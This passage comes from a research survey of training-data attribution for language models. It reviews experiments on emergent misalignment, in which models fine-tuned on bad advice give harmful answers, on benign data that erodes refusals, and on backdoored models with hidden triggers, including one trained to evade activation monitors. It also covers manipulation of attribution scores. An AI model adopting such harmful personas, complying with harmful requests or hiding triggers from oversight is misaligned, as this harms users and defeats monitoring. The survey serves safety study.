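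The damage was also specific, as removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Related phenomena shared about twice as many of the chosen sentences as unrelated ones. Dai and colleagues argue that this makes grammar a better testing ground than facts. When an influential text doesn't state a fact, it is hard to tell whether the text matters or is just noise. With grammar, researchers can use linguistic theory to suggest why a sentence without a construction would help a model learn that construction.

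Some of this indirect evidence was more direct than the name suggests, because a few of the filters matched only words from a fixed list. For example, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun because "products" was not on the list. The largest drops also tended to be for constructions that the models had barely learned. In those cases, removing sentences may only have shifted the models' preferences for the artificial wording of the test.

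Even so, the experiment shows that a sentence can lack the property and still matter to how a model learns it. The share of top-ten examples with the property therefore doesn't measure how well a method finds causes. That share also depends on how far down the ranking one looks. For sentences with "there are", direct evidence made up 90% of the top 100 but only 15% of the top 60,000, so reading only the top results would give a misleading picture of what the model learned from.

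The results also depend on how the property is defined. Dai and colleagues tested reflexives with pairs from the same collection used in *Under the Influence*. In these pairs, the subject contains a relative clause, as in "actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves". They counted a training sentence as direct evidence only if it had such a clause, and 1.4% of the top 100 sentences qualified. They counted a simpler sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", as indirect evidence, but it would have been a hit under the broader definition in *Under the Influence*.

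### Invented articles with a known source

Some researchers avoid ambiguous sources by writing the training texts themselves. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, created 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They further pretrained nine language models on these articles and asked the models short questions about the articles. An attribution method then had to find the article that supported each answer.

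The benchmark is designed so that matching words or topics is not enough. Many articles have an "anti-document", which keeps the topic, the name and much of the wording but removes or changes the facts needed for the answer. Some questions are also disguised, for instance by irrelevant text around them or indirect phrasing.

The best of 11 text-search methods put a correct source in the top ten 37.3% of the time, which shows that text search is weaker than the earlier results suggest when it can't rely on shared words. Li and colleagues also trained a ranker on examples of answers and their sources, with anti-documents among the wrong choices, and it reached 52.2% on articles it had not seen in training. The comparison did not include influence functions, so it doesn't show whether gradient-based methods would do better.

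The benchmark also measures only support. An anti-document might teach a model a fictional person's name and so make a correct answer more likely, but ranking it highly would still count as a mistake. That rule is right for citing a source or checking a claim, but not for predicting the effect of removing the document.

### Poor methods or diffuse evidence

The low share of relevant sentences for facts could mean that the methods are poor, or that models learn facts from many texts that each contribute a little.

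The methods make errors. K-FAC found more relevant sentences than gradient similarity for all four grammatical phenomena, so at least part of the shortfall comes from crude approximations. Normalising the gradients pushes short fragments up the ranking, and no theory of learning would predict the podcast result. But TracIn's nearly perfect results on invented entities suggest that gradients can find the source when a fact has no other support, at least among a few hundred candidates.

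There is also good evidence that factual knowledge is diffuse. In *Under the Influence*, the model trained on Wikipedia correctly recalled 659 of the facts that its corpus supported well. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities in a fact, and all sentences mentioning the rarer entities. The model trained on the filtered text still recalled 398 of the 659 facts (60%). The filter may have missed some spellings, and some of the answers were probably good guesses. But good guesses also depend on diffuse evidence, because the model has to learn from other texts which answers are likely.

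For grammar, Dai and colleagues' removal experiment largely answers the question, since the highly ranked sentences without the construction turned out to be important. For facts, both explanations probably hold, but how much each contributes is unclear. *Under the Influence* chose which sentences to remove by the entities they mentioned, not by how highly a method had ranked them.

A similar experiment for facts would remove the highly ranked sentences that mention only one of the entities and retrain the model. The control should remove the same number of lower-ranked sentences about the same entity, because losing any mention of Warsaw might hurt the model's answers about it. If removing the highly ranked sentences hurt the answers more, those sentences would be real but diffuse evidence. Otherwise, most of them would be noise.

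Invented facts would allow an even sharper test. Researchers could write training texts about a thousand made-up people, giving the native language of half of them and only the birthplace of the rest. A good method should rank the sentence stating the language first where there is one, and the birthplace sentence first where the model correctly guesses the language from it. A method that returned other mentions of the language in both cases would be tracing the answer word rather than what the model learned about the person.

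## Does removing the traced examples reduce harmful output?

A training example can influence a model without having the property being traced, so reading the top-ranked examples can't show whether removing them would help. Researchers have tested this by removing those examples, retraining the model and measuring how often it still produces the unwanted behavior. Removal works well when the bad examples form a distinct part of the data, but a language model can usually find such examples too, just by reading the data. Removal has mostly failed to change a chatbot's general habits, such as presenting both sides of every question.

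### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, because researchers can produce it on demand. They fine-tune a well-behaved model on a few thousand bad answers of one kind, such as unsafe advice about car repairs, and the model then gives harmful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 count as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

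Training on good advice about the same subjects has no comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the misalignment. Models trained on insecure code also stay aligned if the prompts explain that the code is for teaching. The subject of the bad advice matters less. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar rates of misalignment for GPT-4o after training on wrong answers in fields from health to car maintenance. It also reports that subtle errors cause slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

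A common explanation is that the model already knows how to play a harmful character, and fine-tuning strengthens that character instead of teaching only the narrow task. Vetter and colleagues found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active during such fine-tuning, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. But most of the features that changed had no clear connection with alignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further: it extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned training and intervenes on them.

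If this is right, the bad examples bring out a character that the model learned earlier. Removing those examples can still reduce harmful output, as long as nothing else in the fine-tuning data brings out the same character.

The main experiments from 2026 differ in what the model trained on and how much the researchers removed:

| Experiment | Fine-tuning data | Share removed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
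| Kowal and colleagues | Half bad, half harmless | Various | Other attribution methods |
| Rosser and Lee, planted data | Half bad, half harmless | 50% | Random removal, LLM judge |
| Paulo and colleagues | All bad | Mainly 20% | Random removal, a safety classifier |
| Goodfire | Ordinary preference data | Up to 8% | Random removal, LLM judge |
| Rosser and Lee, general habits | Ordinary fine-tuning data | 10% or 25% | Random removal, LLM judge |

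### Bad examples that a judge can recognise

Kowal and colleagues mixed harmless examples with an equal number of extreme opinions, insecure programs, bad medical answers or mistakes in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture, ranked the examples, removed some and trained again. An LLM judge then rated how "evil" the model's answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the model's "evil" score in every training mixture. Kowal and colleagues found that Concept Influence, which traces a direction in the activations, worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, this raised the score from about 1 to about 10.

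They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then used the vector filter, the fastest shortcut to Concept Influence, to rank the data by safety. Training on only the 5% ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. That is a good result for a method that takes so little computation, although all these "evil" scores are very low.

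The main comparisons in that work were between attribution methods, which leaves open whether someone could have found the bad examples by reading them. Rosser and Lee tested this with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method of removal | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
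| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Differences in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found almost all the bad examples. EK-FAC did barely better than random removal. Each rate was measured on 800 answers, so sampling chance alone could produce a gap of 1.8 percentage points. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method did, yet left the model twice as misaligned. Either the bad examples it missed were especially harmful or the training runs differed by chance.

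This was an easy test for a judge, because risky financial advice differs from ordinary conversation in subject as well as quality. Mixing bad advice with ordinary chat also tends to weaken emergent misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Small differences between methods are hard to detect when the starting rate is so low.

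Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice so that an example's subject didn't reveal whether it was bad. Their baseline was WildGuard, a language model trained to classify requests and answers as harmful or safe. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC chose changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing those WildGuard chose. A method can therefore be worse at recognising bad examples and still be as good at choosing which ones to remove, presumably because some bad examples affect misalignment much more than others.

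### A few unsafe examples among thousands

Bad examples usually make up far less than half of a real dataset. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if every unsafe example comes first and about 0.007 if the order is random. In a second version of the test, they added about 100 conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request. These are the averages over three sources of unsafe data:

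| Method | Model | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Its own | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Activation similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

LESS is a form of gradient similarity designed for selecting fine-tuning data. Like the other attribution methods, it often misclassified refusals as unsafe examples, because both kinds of example begin with a harmful request. Removing these refusals could make a model less safe.

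The ranking changed when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained. They tested three models with three sources of unsafe data, without refusals in the mixture. In all nine cases, the model gave fully harmful answers less often after LESS's top 30 were removed than after WildGuard's were. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of prompts, the rate was 86% with no removal, 86% after removing WildGuard's examples and 72% after removing LESS's. But in one case, removing LESS's examples raised the rate from 38.7% to 42.0%, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

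In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) included refusals when they retrained. They hid 65 to 97 unsafe examples among more than 40,000 others, confirmed a few of them with a safety classifier and human checkers, and then searched for training examples with similar gradients. On one of their two datasets, this method was less accurate than WildGuard at finding unsafe examples, with an average precision of 0.74 against 0.86. However, after they removed each method's top 100 examples and retrained Llama 3 8B, harmful prompts succeeded 5% of the time with their method and 15% with WildGuard. The test used only 20 prompts, so these rates represent one success and three.

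Their results agree with those of Jiao and colleagues and of Paulo and colleagues. WildGuard was better at recognising harmful text, but gradients did at least as well at choosing what to remove. Each comparison has weaknesses, but together they are fairly good evidence that gradients contain some information about training effects that a safety classifier lacks. Gradient scores can also screen data before training. *GradShield* (2026) screens examples that users submit for fine-tuning, using a first-order score that needs no Hessian.

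A safety classifier is also limited to the harms it was built to detect. Pan and colleagues trained models to predict occupations from biographies and added 150 biased examples to 10,000 others. This widened the gap between how often Llama 3 8B recognised male and female physicians from 4 to 16 percentage points. Removing the 100 examples with the most similar gradients reduced the gap only to 14 points. For Gemma 2 9B, the same method reduced the gap from 8 points to 2, its size without the biased data. Removing examples chosen by the similarity of their text embeddings widened Llama's gap to 28 points. A language model with suitable instructions might have done better than embeddings, but this comparison didn't include one.

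### When every example is bad

If all the fine-tuning data consists of bad advice, even a perfect classifier can't choose between the examples. Paulo and colleagues used this situation to ask whether some bad examples cause more misalignment than others. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, removed a fifth of them and repeated the training 12 times for each condition:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
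|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The fifth WildGuard considered most harmful | About 45% |
| The fifth WildGuard considered least harmful | About 47% |

The ranking was informative throughout, not only at its ends. The researchers split the data into tenths by influence and trained on each separately. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential produced one about 20 points lower. Simple gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC.

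Removing the most influential fifth of the examples is not much of a remedy, because four answers in ten are still misaligned. The bad-advice examples are highly redundant. A random 5% of them, fewer than 300, produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. The removal result is more useful as evidence that the influence scores measure something real.

Part of an example's influence on broad misalignment may be how well it teaches the narrow task, since training on the least influential fifth also made the model worse at giving bad career advice, with a rate slightly below 80% instead of about 95%. Paulo and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. The influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding that subtle errors misalign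 GPT-4o slightly more, although that experiment compared whole datasets on a different model. Choosing training data by the judge's ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by EK-FAC did.

The scores also depend on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, removing the top of the ranking rather than the bottom generally made less difference than it did with OLMo's own scores. A developer who wants the full benefit therefore has to compute the scores on their own model, whereas a judge's ratings of a dataset can be used for any model.

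### Harmless examples that weaken safety training

A judge looking for harmful text also cannot identify examples whose text is harmless. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied why fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests. They removed examples with harmful prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They then selected the 100 remaining examples that most resembled known harmful ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on those alone.

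The original model never gave a fully harmful answer to the test requests. After training on 100 random examples, it did so 13% of the time. The rate was 67% when the 100 examples were chosen by gradients, 71% when they were chosen by activations, and 66% when they were openly harmful. On another dataset, Dolly, the rate was 53% with examples chosen by gradients and 32% with examples chosen by activations.

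Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematical problems, possibly because such answers comply immediately and training on them makes the model more likely to do the same when it should refuse. Someone reading for harmful content would have passed over these examples, although researchers who know the pattern could now tell a judge to look for it. He and colleagues trained on the selected examples alone, so the experiment shows that the examples can do damage but not that removing them from the full collection would prevent it.

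A trait can also pass between models through texts that don't mention it. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases written by a model that liked dolphins made another copy of the model prefer dolphins more often. The increase was 19 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins and 18 when they contradicted the preference. In a related failure with more serious behaviour, reported in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B stayed misaligned after researchers removed the harmful actions from its fine-tuning data, and the tool names in the remaining data did not indicate the cause.

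If every text from a source carries a little of the trait, ranking individual texts with gradients or a judge may not help much. Dropping the whole source is more promising. The work on paraphrases suggests recording which model produced each text and testing that model for unwanted traits.

### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers added the harmful data themselves. But Goodfire traced a behaviour that arose by accident in preference training, in which OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction.

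Repeating the preference training without the 30,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers that Goodfire's probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. The model's performance in mathematics and instruction following did not noticeably change, but it refused harmless requests slightly more often. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced the rate by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Swapping has a larger effect because it trains the model to refuse, whereas removal only stops training it to comply.

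Many of these pairs appear to have been mislabelled. Several models had answered each prompt, and the answer that GPT-4o scored highest on a rubric became the preferred one. An answer that complied with a harmful request could presumably outscore a refusal because it followed the instructions better.

The alternatives to the probe were an LLM judge, which ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was, and a version of LESS adapted to preference training. Both reduced the behaviour more than the probe did when the fewest pairs were removed, but less than the probe did when 30,000 were removed. This suggests that all three methods ranked relevant pairs at the very top, and that the probe's ranking remained useful further down. Once built, the probe was also the cheapest, at about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

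Goodfire achieved the largest reduction, 84%, by removing every pair that contained an answer from any of four models. A variant of the probe had identified these four among the 20 models that supplied answers. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, so it is a much larger change to the data than removing 30,000 pairs. However, it caused no significant loss in mathematics performance, and a developer can do it without relying on the score of any single example.

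### Taught or only brought out

Rosser and Lee applied the same methods to seven chatbot behaviours and got a very different result. The behaviours were using bold text, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, taken from just before its chat training, on 25,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest and trained again.

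Removing the traced examples reliably changed only one of the seven habits, refusal. For the other six, no method consistently did better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Even deleting the bold markers from every training example didn't change how often the model used bold.

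Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning brought out most of these habits instead of teaching them. The model had already seen instructions and worked reasoning earlier in training, so it may have learned then to act as an assistant and picked up all the habits that go with that role. Almost any fine-tuning data could then bring out the role and its habits together.

Their best evidence comes from training on coding problems alone. The model still leaned liberal and presented both sides, although it had been trained on no political conversations. It didn't refuse harmful requests any more than before, but refusals returned when they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on much less material of this kind.

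The model may also have learned the habits from almost every example, with each contributing a little. The coding experiment fits this too, since coding answers could carry traces of a general style. Either way, there is no small set of responsible examples to remove. The habit of telling users that their feelings are valid is harder to explain. The model seems to have learned it during fine-tuning, because the version before fine-tuning rarely continued a reply that way, yet filtering still failed.

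To save computation, Rosser and Lee trained only an adapter on about 1% of the original data. The resulting model gave usable answers as an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 chatbot. Some of the measured change in habits may therefore be a change in whether the model worked as a chatbot at all.

Emergent misalignment also seems to bring out something the model already had, yet filtering works against it when the training data mixes bad examples with ordinary conversations. Removing the bad half removes the cause, because the ordinary conversations that remain don't bring out a harmful character. They do bring out an assistant's habits, so removing a quarter of them leaves plenty of others with the same effect.

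### How much to remove and how to build the query

Redundancy also explains why the amount removed matters so much. If a dataset has several thousand bad examples and a few hundred can produce the full effect, a method has to find nearly all of them before the behaviour disappears, so its ranking has to be accurate far beyond the top ten. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, removing a random half of the bad examples lowered misalignment by only about a quarter. When a dataset contains fewer than 100 unsafe examples, removing 30 of them can make a clear difference.

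The choice of query is also important. Jiao and colleagues usually used known unsafe examples as the query. When they used the model's own harmful answers instead, the average precision of LESS for Pythia-1B fell from 0.72 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.0 to 0.002 on another, which is no better than random order. A likely reason, given by Pan and colleagues, is that most words in a long harmful answer are ordinary, and their gradients outweigh those of the harmful parts.

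Contrasting harmful answers with safe ones helps, much as contrasting correct and incorrect sentences did for some kinds of grammar. He and colleagues ranked examples by their gradients' similarity to harmful answers minus their similarity to safe answers to the same requests. On Alpaca, when they used the harmful answers alone, the 100 highest-ranked examples led to harmful answers 47% of the time and the 100 lowest-ranked 53%, so the ranking did not pick out the more harmful examples. Subtracting similarity to safe answers changed these figures to 67% and 4%. He and colleagues also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is complying or refusing.

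The gradient methods with the best results in other experiments used similar contrasts. Paulo and colleagues gave opposite weights to aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, and Goodfire's version of LESS paired each harmful answer with a harmless one. The contrast may partly explain why EK-FAC worked better for Paulo and colleagues than for Rosser and Lee, although their experiments also differed in the data and the amount removed. Building the query from half of the test questions worked as well as using all of them, so Paulo and colleagues' results don't depend on using the same questions for the query and the test.

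### What gradients can add to a judge

An LLM judge is the better first choice when the bad examples are recognisable and someone can describe the behaviour. It needs no access to the model, and a person can check its reasons. Gradients are most likely to add something when all the examples look equally bad or equally harmless, or when nobody knows what to tell the judge to look for. They may also help a developer who can remove only a small part of a valuable dataset, because they estimate how much an example matters to a particular model. The evidence for this is promising but limited. WildGuard wasn't designed to grade degrees of harm, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, and their judge used five general ratings instead of instructions based on what the model had done wrong.

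A decisive test would give the LLM judge a better chance of finding the responsible training examples by letting it read several of the model's unwanted answers before scoring every example. Researchers could run this test on four kinds of fine-tuning data: mixed good and bad advice, bad advice alone, harmless instructions that weaken refusals, and ordinary conversations that bring out a habit. For each kind, they would group examples with the same score and remove half of each group, choosing either at random or by EK-FAC. If EK-FAC's choices reduced the unwanted behaviour more than random ones, gradients would have to contain information that the judge missed.

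Adding removal by the judge alone, by EK-FAC alone and by a probe would bring the number of ways of choosing examples to five. Testing each on the four datasets with three amounts of data, and 12 training runs for each combination, would take 720 runs. Jiao and colleagues needed about 24 GPU-hours to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, so the whole test would take roughly 17,000 GPU-hours. Existing results suggest that EK-FAC would help with bad advice alone and with harmless instructions, but make little difference to the habit.

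## Other uses of an attribution, and the damage a wrong one can do

Rewriting a training example can change a model more than deleting it, as happened when Goodfire swapped labels. Attribution scores have other uses, including unlearning, monitoring and payment, and each use can tolerate different errors.

### Rewriting influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these remedies on abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data by its influence on 300 abstaining answers. They selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They then tried deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and replacing only their answers, and retrained after each change.

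Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Replacing the answers worked in both directions. Abstaining answers made the models abstain more often, and direct answers made them abstain less. This table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on the abstaining answers:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to promote abstention, rewritten | Examples predicted to oppose it, rewritten |
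|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The influence formula suggests why rewriting an example has a larger effect than deleting it. Suppose an example's original answer contributes $-0.2$ to the model's tendency to abstain, and an abstaining answer to the same question would contribute 3. Deleting the example raises the tendency by 0.2, but rewriting it to abstain raises it by 3.2.

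The scores describe the original answers, so it isn't obvious that they should also identify which examples to give new answers. They seem to work for this because examples at both ends of the ranking often involved unanswerable questions. A probe for unanswerability chose examples that worked about as well for reducing abstention but much worse for increasing it, probably because many of them already had abstaining answers. The comparison of selection methods used only the smallest model and did not include an LLM judge, which might also have found the unanswerable questions.

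Rewriting had a larger side effect when Luo and colleagues applied it to refusals of harmful requests. On one set of disguised harmful requests, it raised OLMo2-7B's safety score from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples raised the score to 0.80. But the model's score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

### Unlearning with a parameter step

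An influence function estimates where the parameters would be without a training example, so a developer can try moving them there directly. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) calls this influence unlearning. To remove example $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples, the step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z;\theta).$$

In the earlier example of the four numbers, this step would leave a quarter of the 10's effect in place.

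The step can also miss the effect entirely, as it would in the earlier two-parameter model, where the deleted example had a gradient of zero at the end of training. A text that a language model has memorised also has a gradient close to zero, so the step may be far too small for the texts people most want to remove.

*SIMU* (2025) notes that the usual difficulties with the Hessian and with approximation errors also apply to unlearning in language models. *IMU* (2025) addresses a harder case, in which privacy, storage or ownership constraints leave the developer with only the current model and the data to be forgotten. The developer then can't use the remaining training data to check that the model has kept its other abilities.

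The best check of unlearning is to retrain a model without the forgotten data and compare it with the unlearned model on the forgotten examples, the retained ones and new ones. A high loss on a forgotten text isn't enough, because the retrained model may predict that text quite well from similar ones, and an unusually high loss can even reveal which text someone removed. Testers also try to infer whether an example was in the training data, or fine-tune the model briefly to see whether the forgotten material returns suspiciously fast. Retraining a large model is usually impractical, which leaves only these indirect checks, and they can show that unlearning failed but can't prove that it succeeded.

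### Flagging outputs that trusted data doesn't explain

Attribution can also help monitor a model whose training data is unavailable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start from a small trusted set of examples that the model is known to handle normally. They use the sampling behind the Bayesian influence function to check whether the loss on the model's new answer rises and falls with the losses on the trusted examples.

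Suppose four changes to the parameters alter the loss on a trusted example by 1, $-1$, 2 and $-2$. If the same changes alter the loss on an ordinary answer by 2, $-2$, 4 and $-4$, the correlation between the two sets of loss changes is 1. If they alter the loss on an answer produced by a hidden trigger by 1, 1, $-1$ and $-1$, the correlation with the trusted example is 0, and the method flags the answer.

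The researchers tested this on image classifiers with planted triggers. They rated each defence on how much it reduced successful attacks and how much accuracy the classifier lost, combined into a score where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. With triggers in 5% of the training images, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. With triggers in 0.1% of the images, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59.

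They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The method distinguished triggered answers from normal ones with an area under the detection curve of 0.98, while methods that examine activations reached at most 0.76. It also worked on a model trained to hide its trigger from activation-based methods. But a fixed hostile reply is easy to spot without these methods. Detecting a plausible answer that the model produced for a bad reason would be a harder and more useful test.

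False alarms could be a problem. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted examples. If one answer in 10,000 came from a trigger, that would give about 500 false alarms for each real case. They suggest first using a monitor that needs less compute, then using their method to confirm its findings.

### Training a model to label its sources

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) build attribution into training. They give each dataset a tag and train the model on every example both as it is and with a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later adds the marker to a new prompt, the model follows its answer with a tag.

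DebugLM trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, in two stages. Both models gave the right tag for about 96% of held-out questions. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to recognise the datasets from the text, did slightly better, at 98% and 99%. But when the answers were reduced to single letters, methods that examine finished answers did much worse, while DebugLM's models remained accurate.

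The tags can also switch off a dataset's material without retraining. When the prompt included a dataset's tag, the models refused nearly all questions from that dataset and almost none from the others.

These accuracy figures show that the model can recognise which dataset a question belongs to, but not that the dataset caused the answer. The tag for a medical dataset would count as correct even if the model had learned the relevant fact in pretraining. Testing the causal claim would require retraining the model without that dataset. Adding the method to a finished model also requires further training, and Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

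### What payment requires of a score

A fair division of money requires the right size for each contribution, not just the right order. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, consider a contract that pays a musician, or another owner of a music catalogue, a fixed fee $f$ plus a royalty:

$$\text{payment} = f + \rho\, \hat{a}\, \pi.$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the catalogue's attribution score, $\pi$ is the platform's revenue, and $\rho$ is the royalty rate. With $a^*$ for the catalogue's true contribution, they define the informativeness of the score as

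$$I = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{a}, a^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat{a})},$$

which is normally between 0 for pure noise and 1 for a score that tracks the true contribution. Their recommended royalty rate is $I/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\alpha$ measures how much the owner dislikes unpredictable income. If $\alpha$ is 2, perfect attribution gives a rate of 50% and an informativeness of 0.1 gives 5%, with the fixed fee making up the difference. The recommendation treats matching pay to contribution as a goal in itself. A platform that cared only about profit would offer a fixed fee, because it would have to compensate owners for the risk in a royalty.

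To measure how informative real scores are, one study fine-tuned an audio generator on 22 artists' catalogues and retrained it without each catalogue in turn. Attribution was precise enough to make royalties better than a fixed fee for at most one of the 22 artists. EK-FAC and D-TRAK were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. If that factor were the same for every artist, it would cancel out when a fixed sum of money is divided in proportion to their scores. But several artists had a positive score from one method and a negative score from the other, which rescaling can't fix.

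Part of the mismatch may be due to chance in training, since Zhang and colleagues trained only one model without each catalogue. However, no artist qualified in their second experiment either, which used 100 artists and a model that generates melodies and harmonies. They estimate that achieving half the possible benefit of accurate attribution would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

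Better measurement also can't settle what is fair. The owners of two nearly identical songs would get nothing under a leave-one-out score and half each under a kernel sum, so the contract has to specify which rule applies.

### Who uses attribution for payment

The Swedish rights society STIM has gone furthest towards using attribution for payment. In September 2025 it licensed the music-generation start-up Songfox, whose outputs the attribution company Sureel traces to the original works (Desmarais, 2025). STIM divides the money for training equally among all licensed works and uses attribution only to divide the money from generated music. If attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM divides that money according to how the works were used in the training data. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and at first it requires monthly analyses from licensees, partly to evaluate the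 technology.

Developers have to integrate Sureel's technology into training. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* notes that the licence therefore doesn't help artists collect money from companies such as Suno and Udio, which trained their models without it.

Other organisations are at an earlier stage. The Canadian rights society SOCAN (2026) has approved Musical AI as an attribution partner, but the two are still exploring how to use the technology, and payment is a future goal. Sony expects its tracing technology to let songwriters demand compensation for unauthorised use, according to Kyodo News' *Sony develops technology to trace origin of AI-made music* (2026).

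Neither STIM nor SOCAN mentions a court or regulator that relies on attribution scores. Governments can also arrange payment without these scores, because the money from a blanket licence could be divided without tracing any output. An Indian government committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence for AI developers in December 2025, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

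Giving credit without payment is less demanding. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows users of a music generator the training songs most similar to their output. The 26 people who tried it responded very positively. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that combines a licence fee for all training data with credit and tiny payments when an output closely resembles a rare creative element of someone's work. Both systems rely on resemblance, which people can check for themselves, although it doesn't prove influence.

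### Gaming the scores

When payments depend on attribution scores, people have a reason to manipulate them. In the experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), attackers who controlled about 1% of the training data increased their share of the payments two- to eightfold. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) points out that developers' use of influence scores to assess fairness creates another reason to manipulate them. Influence scores can also help someone alter training data for harmful purposes.

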